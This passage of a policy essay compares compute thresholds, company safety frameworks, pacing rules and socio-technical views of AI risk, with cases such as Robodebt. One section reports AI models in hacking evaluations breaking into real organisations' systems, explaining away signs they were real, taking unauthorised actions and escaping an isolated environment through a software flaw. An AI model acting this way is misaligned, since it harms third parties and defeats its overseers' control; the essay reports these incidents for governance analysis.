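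Supporters of the state laws reply that nobody knows enough yet to write that requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes a dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench bad policies and one that waits may leave people unprotected. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

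California still has limited means of verifying what companies report under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* lists decisions the state has yet to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials will sort incident reports. It also calls for a stronger system of outside evaluation. Without verification, SB 53 will produce mostly documents that companies have written about themselves.

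### A rough filter, and the case against it

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has been among the main defenders of compute thresholds as a first filter rather than a measure of danger. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. A regulator can use this simple test to decide which few models need more demanding tests.

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), when she led research at Cohere, a company that trains language models. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the formula above, the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens), less than a fifth of Falcon's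 roughly 3.8 × 10^24 (180 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens).

Because the two models are a year apart, the comparison is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but little evidence about whether the biggest training runs in any one year tend to produce the most capable models. Hooker proposed thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk, which is close to what a defender of compute thresholds as a first filter would accept.

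Her objections to what a count of training operations leaves out are harder to answer. Better data, distillation and extra computing at run time can all raise capability without showing up fully in that count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the replies. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as practical but agree that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues offer the most detailed technical defence of the EU's threshold but leave run-time enforcement as an open problem. Nobody in this exchange argues that a compute threshold is sufficient by itself.

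A fixed compute threshold can become outdated quickly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year (a figure chosen for illustration), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. Companies also keep spending more, so more models cross the threshold. According to Maldonado, in February 2025 Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same threshold would then cover many models that are no longer near the frontier and miss some small ones with abilities that once worried legislators.

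LawAI considers errors in both directions plausible, so it concludes that a law with a threshold needs a way to update it. It warned California that such mechanisms tend to be dropped from bills unless someone pushes for them. The Commission can change the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, while California's SB 53, as Maldonado points out, requires only an annual reassessment. The Commission's slow progress in 2026 suggests that a regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it.

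How much a threshold's errors matter depends on the duty it triggers. A company wrongly covered by a law that requires developers to publish a safety framework loses some staff time and legal fees. Annual audits increase the burden, and a limit on research would increase it much more. Missing a dangerous model is also more serious if officials treat every model below the threshold as safe. A threshold that works tolerably well for disclosure may therefore be too crude for stronger rules.

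### Compute at run time

Capability gains that don't come from the model itself, such as those from letting it reason for longer, are a particular problem for laws that count only training compute. Ansari compared three threshold regimes: the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked), and Britain's emerging code of practice. None attaches an obligation to inference, the running of a model after training. The comparison leaves out the American state laws, whose thresholds also count only training compute.

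These laws also cover what happens after training. Once a model has crossed the compute threshold, its developer must report serious incidents in the EU, and large developers in California must assess risks from internal use. The gap concerns a model below the threshold that someone makes more capable by using more compute to run it. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a system trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by making repeated attempts and reasoning for longer. The danger is limited because users pay for the extra compute on every question, which makes this an expensive way to serve millions of customers. However, an attacker may need only a few good answers.

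Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. Ansari notes that this shows the components are available, but it doesn't show that they would withstand an opponent. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, but controls on the platform around it can survive.

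Cloud companies are the obvious candidates to help monitor compute, since they often rent out computers for both training and inference. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari discusses, would make them check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check theirs. A training customer is usually a large organisation with a job that lasts for weeks, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many generated by software. Monitoring those requests would reveal what individual people ask, so a rule on inference compute would intrude much further on privacy than a training threshold does.

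### Spending, revenue and tested capability

Legislators who distrust compute as a trigger can regulate the company instead. A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for this because regulating models and regulating uses both face serious objections. Rules on use can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, even though they leave developers free to experiment. Regulating the largest developers as organisations would let a law cover their security, internal use of AI and research practices without a new decision on whether each model qualifies.

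| Trigger | What a regulator needs to know | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations, which a developer can estimate beforehand | Distilled models, more efficient methods, heavy use of run-time compute |
| Spending on AI research | The developer's accounts | A cheap copy of an expensive model, or research moved to another firm |
| Revenue | The developer's sales | A rich laboratory that has nothing to sell yet |
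| Tested capability | Results of reliable tests | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out, and models nobody has tested |

Revenue is the easiest of these triggers to check and the least related to danger. It makes more sense as a measure of who can afford compliance, which is how California uses it. A developer with little revenue still has the basic duties there if its model passes 10^26 FLOP. Spending is more closely related to danger, because research budgets pay for experiments and run-time compute as well as the final training run. Laws can also combine triggers. ARI's federal blueprint of August 2026 covers only a handful of well-resourced developers and uses 10^26 FLOP as part of the definition.

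Under the scaling-based conception, tested capability is the trigger closest to the source of danger. Maldonado, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on the abilities relevant to each risk. This would stop a law from treating two equally capable models differently because one took more compute to train.

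Under a capability trigger, somebody must test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested. A first filter that doesn't require testing would avoid this problem, and compute is the obvious candidate. Maldonado's wish to keep the category small by following the frontier is also in some tension with defining it by dangerous abilities. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't lose that ability when a competitor releases something better. A definition relative to the best current models would cover only the leaders, whereas one based on dangerous abilities would take in more models each year unless society's defences also improve.

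### What companies promise

Companies have used capability thresholds since 2023, in policies of the form "if a model can do this, we will take these precautions". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical", meaning it could open up entirely new ways to cause severe harm, also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way, and its September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation.

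Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided an early example of a capability threshold in use. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, including filters on dangerous biological questions and better protection against theft of the model. The relevant threshold was the ability to give real help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make biological weapons. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed this threshold, but they had not ruled it out, so Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

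But the company that sets a threshold can also change the requirements attached to it. In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back the training of more capable models if it could not have adequate safeguards ready. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. There is a serious argument for both changes, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But they also mean that a company's precautions depend on its competitors, not just on what its model can do.

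ARI treats such retreats as a reason for federal law. The state laws require companies to publish and follow frameworks that were once voluntary, so an official can penalise a developer for breaking its own rules. But a developer that first weakens its rules, and says so openly, faces less risk of a penalty. Governments would also find it hard to agree on a common replacement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills, the EU's Act and company frameworks up to June 2026, finds that broad agreement breaks down over definitions and scope.

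### Limits on pace

Under all these rules, a developer can move as fast as it likes as long as it tests, publishes and reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down. Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026) reports that he asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety, and adds that Europe had put much of this into law a year earlier. Four days later, Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported a similar appeal by the president of the European Commission.

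Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific. He opposes a general pause but proposes, among other measures, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. A model can speed up research before its release, so the wait would give outsiders time to examine it before it is used that way.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a 90-day wait would leave a company's researchers working with a model roughly 3.5 points weaker than its best. This handicap is modest, less than half the gap between the two models in METR's eight-hour experiment. If progress doubled in speed, the same wait would leave them 7 points behind. The wait therefore has little effect at today's pace and more if research accelerates, which is the situation it is meant for.

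A bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, described in *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would write a similar wait into law and also limit the computing power used for research. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, these companies could devote only a certain share of their computing power to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. For some time after the last change to a model, they could train it, test it and sell access to it, but not use it to automate their own research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

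A company could comply with a cap on the share of its computing power used for research by expanding, without doing less research. Under a 40% cap, a company that uses 60 of its 100 units for research could cut research to 40 units. It could also expand to 150 units, use the extra 50 to serve customers, and keep using 60 for research. In the short run, chips are scarce, so the cap would limit research. Over a few years, it would favour companies with many customers over those that mostly do research.

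Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms carry some weight. They think it might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. They worry most that the wait and the cap apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Methods improve so quickly that a new model just below this threshold could outperform the larger, older models that a company could use after waiting several months. A company could then avoid the delay by doing its research with small models. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. A compute threshold works well enough for deciding who must publish a report, but in this bill it would give the regulated companies a reason to stay just below it.

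They also find enforcement weak. Companies could choose how to count their own operations, and independent verification of how they divide their computing power would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Research could also move to a startup outside the bill's scope, which could immediately use a large developer's newest model for AI research without that use counting towards the developer's cap. The results might then reach the developer.

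## Risk as a product of technology, people and institutions

Compute and capability thresholds apply to models and to the companies that build them. Under the socio-technical conception, the same system can be harmless in one office but do severe damage in another, depending on the people and institutions around it. A regulator who takes this view has to find out what a system is used for, who relies on it, and who can stop it.

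The idea is older than modern AI. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute studied British coal mines that had brought in new machinery. The machines worked, but the new shifts had broken up the small teams that used to look after a whole stretch of coalface, and both output and morale suffered. Their successors used the word "socio-technical" for the view that managers must design machinery and the organisation of work together.

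### Safety as a matter of control

Engineers who study accidents have made the idea more precise. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified, whereas traditional investigations look for a broken part or a careless operator. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the software probably treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs had not broken, and the software met its written requirements.

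Leveson's method is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that would lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls what, from software up through managers to regulators, including the actions available at each level and the feedback that comes back. Good control needs a goal, the power to act, an accurate model of the thing under control, and feedback to keep that model accurate. In a companion procedure, the analyst checks whether each control action could be dangerous if it is not taken, is taken in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon.

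STAMP does not need the probabilities that the hazard, exposure and vulnerability formula requires. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends it for AI partly for that reason, but concedes that an analysis holds only within the boundary the analyst has drawn. A very detailed diagram may even make matters worse if people assume a system is safe because its analysis is complete.

Researchers have also long disagreed about whether more control helps. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents are normal in complex systems and that each new safeguard adds complexity. Leveson answers that safeguards help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

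### Errors of abstraction

Software engineers manage complexity through abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five errors that result when researchers try to make a model fair in this way. The examples here are simplified.

| Error | What the designer overlooks | Example |
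|---|---|---|
| Framing | Whatever lies beyond the model's inputs and outputs | Testing a court's risk score without studying how judges use it |
| Portability | Differences between one setting and the next | Moving a hiring tool from a bank to a hospital |
| Formalism | Meanings that a formula cannot hold | Reducing fairness to equal error rates, when people also want reasons and a chance to object |
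| Ripple effect | Changes in behaviour that the tool brings about | Managers removing a nurse's check because the software tested well |
| Solutionism | The option of not using technology | Predicting which tenants will miss their rent, when a clearer bill would help more |

Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They distinguish three levels of evaluation. The first is capability, where testers examine what the system produces. The second is human interaction, where they study what people do with it, such as whether nurses accept a wrong suggestion. The third is the effect on wider systems, such as the labour market or public debate. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations stayed at the first level. One reason is surely that capability tests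 take less work, since a program can run ten thousand test questions overnight but researchers have to recruit nurses to study them.

### What older disasters teach

*Unsafe at any AUC* takes its title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety and from a common measure of a model's accuracy. It draws on the literature on disasters to identify six habits that AI companies may share: misjudging risk, rewarding the wrong things, constantly rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility down to the machine's operators.

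Some of its cases closely match the errors that Selbst and colleagues describe. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. The two versions differed in ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An American health programme used a model that took past spending as a measure of how ill a patient was. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had worried about bias and watched for it.

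In other cases, the information existed but did not prevent harm. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that exposed the bank's weakness to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses tied to rising rates set off a bank run, and the bank failed. After an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself. People are bad at such jobs because their attention fades when they have nothing to do. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

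These histories explain how bad habits can end in disaster, but they don't show how often this happens because they leave out the many firms that rush their work and never have an accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* also goes further than its evidence when it rejects the whole question of risk "from AI". Safe parts can make an unsafe system, but it doesn't follow that the parts are never the main problem.

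### Counting failures in 1,331 incidents

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Most came from the OECD's incident monitor, and the rest from two smaller databases. After a pilot, two researchers coded the incidents independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the one closest to the harm.

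| Where the failure lay | Incidents | Share | Largest kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and human context | 779 | 59% | Breach of a setting's norms (398), breach of rules (227), design that invites over-reliance (146) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128), fabrication (47) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

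By the coders' count, a flawed model was the main failure in only about one incident in seven, but the coding is less reliable than such figures suggest. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement about failures was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By convention, researchers draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. The coders had most trouble telling breaches of norms from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Both confusions fall within a single row of the table, so the totals are probably more reliable than the breakdown in the last column.

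A bigger difficulty is that each incident gets only one code. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues code this as unreliable performance, yet they attribute its severity to the lack of a human check before the police came. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The code is malicious use, but the pupils could not have made the pictures without a model capable of producing them. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and reports accelerated after 2022, as image generators spread.

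So the study is better evidence about who could have stepped in than about how much capability matters. Tests of a model's answers would have missed most of these failures, and in Almendralejo the victims had never used the app. Jiao and colleagues also warn that press reports favour sudden, shocking events over gradual ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot, so the corpus can't show the rate of harm among children who use AI.

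### Robodebt

The clearest case for the socio-technical conception involves hardly any technology. In 2015, the Australian government began an automated search for people who had received too much in welfare payments, which the public came to call Robodebt. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight, as the legal magazine LSJ explains. For someone with annual income Y, the method amounts to this:

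Assumed income per fortnight = Y / 26

Entitlement depended on earnings in each particular fortnight, so the assumption failed for people with irregular work. In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. She is entitled to $6,500. But her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would be $50 a fortnight, or $650 in total. The system therefore calculates a debt of $5,850 that she does not owe.

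On its own, the division would have produced a list of people whose records needed checking. Staff used to check them, often by asking employers, and got through about 20,000 cases a year. With automation, the department could start as many in a week, and it now expected recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. Some were too ill or distressed to answer. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed from their files, and that private agencies collected some of the debts.

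Officials had plenty of warning. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Canberra Times reports that in March 2017 Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions, ruled that debts raised this way were unlawful. Other tribunal members reached the same conclusion. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where the decision would have been published. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government did not stop raising debts on averages alone until November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

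The Robodebt scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the political opponents of the ministers who ran the scheme. The cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

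| Link in the chain | What happened | What could have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The department used annual totals to judge fortnightly payments | Payslips or bank records for the fortnights in question |
| Rule | Averaging went ahead despite legal advice | Approval by a lawyer outside the department |
| Burden of proof | Recipients had to disprove the debt | A duty on the department to prove it |
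| Human contact | Letters replaced staff, and protective markers lapsed | A phone call before any debt went to a collector |
| Appeals | The department lost cases and carried on | A duty to appeal a ruling or apply it to everyone |

In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes writes that she had expected to find out how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. In Leveson's terms, the department had feedback from the tribunal and the power to act on it. But its goal was to recover money, and it did not count wrongful debts as failures until a court ruled against them.

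Even if the arithmetic took a thousand operations for each of 500,000 people, the total would be 5 × 10^8, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 is about 2 × 10^16 times as large. A defender of the scaling-based conception could fairly object that dividing by 26 isn't AI and that Robodebt was simply bad government. The division probably wouldn't count as AI under European law either, because a recital of the AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. But replacing the division with a machine-learning model would have changed only the first row of the table. A good model might have led to fewer false accusations, but Carney and everyone else would have found it much harder to see what was wrong with it.

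### When capable models met an open door

Robodebt is an easy case for the socio-technical conception, but a series of incidents at Anthropic is harder because the models involved were among the most capable in existence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The company found a fourth incident in August.

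In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could search. Anthropic says that precautions such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have exposed the problem earlier.

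In July, Anthropic thought this was closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By 9 September it had changed its mind, after its longer investigation found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

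Both the mistake and a capable model were necessary for these four incidents. The techniques in the first three were basic, but every run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, in which the model had to get past one obstacle after another. A model from a few years earlier, given the same open connection, would very probably have made no progress. The model's tendencies mattered too. In Anthropic's later simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

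Two other incidents from the same summer show that a mistake of this kind isn't always needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions. Somebody had still decided to connect the model without its usual safeguards. At OpenAI, models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They gained access through their own skill, whereas at Anthropic access had been left open. Capability and organisational failure can partly substitute for each other, and the more capable a model is, the smaller the lapse that leads to harm. The surrounding organisation matters, as *Unsafe at any AUC* argues, but the same lapse in the same organisation would have been safe with a weaker model.

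### Rules about use, and duties for users

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed set of use-based rules. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine prohibited practices. The ninth, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, including apps like the one in Almendralejo. The tier below the prohibitions covers high-risk uses, including marking exams, sorting job applications, scoring credit, controlling critical infrastructure, and acting as safety components in products such as surgical robots.

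The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep logs, monitor the system in use, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system. This last requirement is meant to prevent moral crumple zones, but a clerk who has formal authority and only four minutes per case may still become one.

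Public bodies and some private firms must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most systems on the list. The assessment must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The list includes AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits. An honest assessment of a machine-learning version of Robodebt would have had to address at least three rows of the table above, but the department responsible ignored its own lawyers and might not have assessed the system honestly.

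None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2027 and those for products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had finished one standard in the set. This is a general difficulty with use-based rules, since it is hard to specify what "adequate oversight" means for exams, loans and surgery alike. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed the duties without fixing this.

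The United States relies more on voluntary guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations using the framework should assign responsibility, work out the context and who could be harmed, measure the risks they find, and act on them. The framework's outlook is close to the socio-technical conception. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the framework is so flexible that every user has to interpret it afresh, and that without consequences, following it can become a formality. It adds that very little research has tested whether such documents make anyone safer.

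Incident reporting is meant to let others learn from a failure. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. At present, most information is not collected systematically. All 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied came from voluntary databases, which depend on journalists, lawsuits and campaigners. Events in the summer of 2026 provide a little evidence that disclosure works. After OpenAI announced its break-out on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and found its first three incidents the next day, the earliest dating from April. The two affected organisations that it reached had not noticed anything.

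### New York's hiring law

The best evidence on whether use-based rules work comes from New York City, which has enforced a law on hiring algorithms since July 2023. An employer that uses software to substantially help or replace human judgement in hiring must get an independent audit for bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

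If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software.

Few employers publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. Outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, and an employer with a bad ratio has an incentive to conclude that it is exempt.

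The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases in the same companies. The department relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know when software has rejected them.

This record is poor, but it is evidence of bad drafting more than evidence against regulating uses. A public register of every hiring tool, including those that merely assist, would have removed most of the ambiguity. The AI Act leaves some of the same discretion, since developers may judge that a system on the high-risk list performs only a narrow task and is therefore exempt from the duties. They must document that judgement, and systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption.

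### Is the view too vague, and too late?

If risk lies in the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions, almost anything could cause it, and a law can't regulate everything. *Unsafe at any AUC* acknowledges that the boundary between a system and its surroundings is hard to define firmly. This weakens the theory as a guide to legislation, but it matters less in a particular case, because an analyst who uses STAMP has to name the losses, the hazards and whoever controls each step. The table of Robodebt's failures is specific enough to draft rules from. But two competent analysts could produce different tables, and a company that faces a fine deserves to know in advance which one applies.

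It is fairer to object that measuring risk under the socio-technical approach takes a lot of work than that it is impossible. The Australian department could first have checked 100 of its automated debts against payslips, and agreed to halt the scheme if more than five were wrong. If one debt in five was false, the chance of finding five or fewer errors would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The check would have taken a few weeks of clerical work. But each deployment needs its own check, whereas one evaluation of a model can serve all its users.

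Agreeing on the limit beforehand matters as much as the sample. Large internet companies do this with an "error budget". A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, engineers can refuse to launch new features. Managers can overrule them, but *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that companies deliberately make this difficult. The budget works partly because downtime also loses the company money. Wrongful debts, by contrast, brought money in, so a welfare department would need an outside body with the power to enforce the limit.

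The last objection is that socio-technical rules take effect only after somebody has been harmed. This is true of incident reporting and anything else that depends on watching a system at work, but impact assessments and trial runs happen before full use, and the legal advice on Robodebt came before its launch. Trial runs also depend on the first errors being small enough to correct. That holds for benefit letters and job rankings, but it may not hold for a model that can help someone build a biological weapon. The first incident there could be the catastrophe, so a regulator has to rely on testing the model and keeping dangerous materials out of reach.

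## Two meanings of emergence

Testing a model before release helps only if the testers look for the right things. People who hold either conception fear that testers will miss something "emergent", but they use the word differently. In the scaling-based conception, emergent abilities are skills that appear in larger models and were absent or unmeasurable in smaller ones. A model can show such an ability on an isolated test computer. In the socio-technical conception, emergent harm comes from interactions among the parts of a system, so examining any part alone won't reveal it. It requires at least two parts that affect each other, and neither has to be new or unusually capable.

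Writers easily switch between the two meanings. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe emergence as system-level patterns that appear without central control, and soon afterwards use the word for a language model that can suddenly do something new. Rylan Schaeffer, a Stanford computer scientist who doubts that emergent abilities are real, told the university's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence in bigger models that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But his research concerns how the scores of one family of models change with size, so it is not evidence about whether several ordinary systems can do damage together.

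### How a score can create a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much, for the same jump. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. GPT-3's developers had suspected that their largest model's design kept it from judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, but Google's PaLM later managed the task with much the same design and about eight times the compute.

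In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Many tests give full marks for a perfect answer and nothing for a nearly perfect one. Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of a perfect answer is:

Success ≈ p^L

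The table applies this to four imaginary models on a ten-step task. Each model is better than the last by the same amount.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Steady progress in the left column becomes a leap in the right column. A short test exaggerates the leap, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time scores zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

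More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA on several of these tests with a metric that gives partial credit for putting some probability on the right answer, the jumps disappeared. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that strict scoring can hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it does not explain why the quality of intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

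The danger may be real even when a jump comes from the scoring. Someone who follows a ten-step recipe for a toxin needs all ten steps to work, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that measures the hazard. Scoring each step gives earlier warning. After the second model in the table, a tester who scored the steps could already have projected the trend with a straight line, while one who counted only finished batches would have had almost no basis for a forecast.

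The same arithmetic applies to an example from Kolt and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while earlier models had solved 2%. If a typical problem took ten steps, a rise in reliability per step from about 68% to 87% would be enough to produce that jump.

### Jumps that survive a better score

Scoring does not fully explain emergence. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions during training. Even with the same kind of partial credit that Schaeffer and colleagues used, it found a turning point once a model's prediction loss fell below a certain level.

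In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed how both sides could be partly right. They trained small models hundreds of times on the same kind of data, changing only the random numbers used in training. When the models had to add numbers longer than any they had trained on, they tended either to master the task or to fail badly, and the two groups stayed separate even on a graded score. But the share of models that mastered the task rose gradually with size. A laboratory that trains one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump near the size at which success becomes more common than failure.

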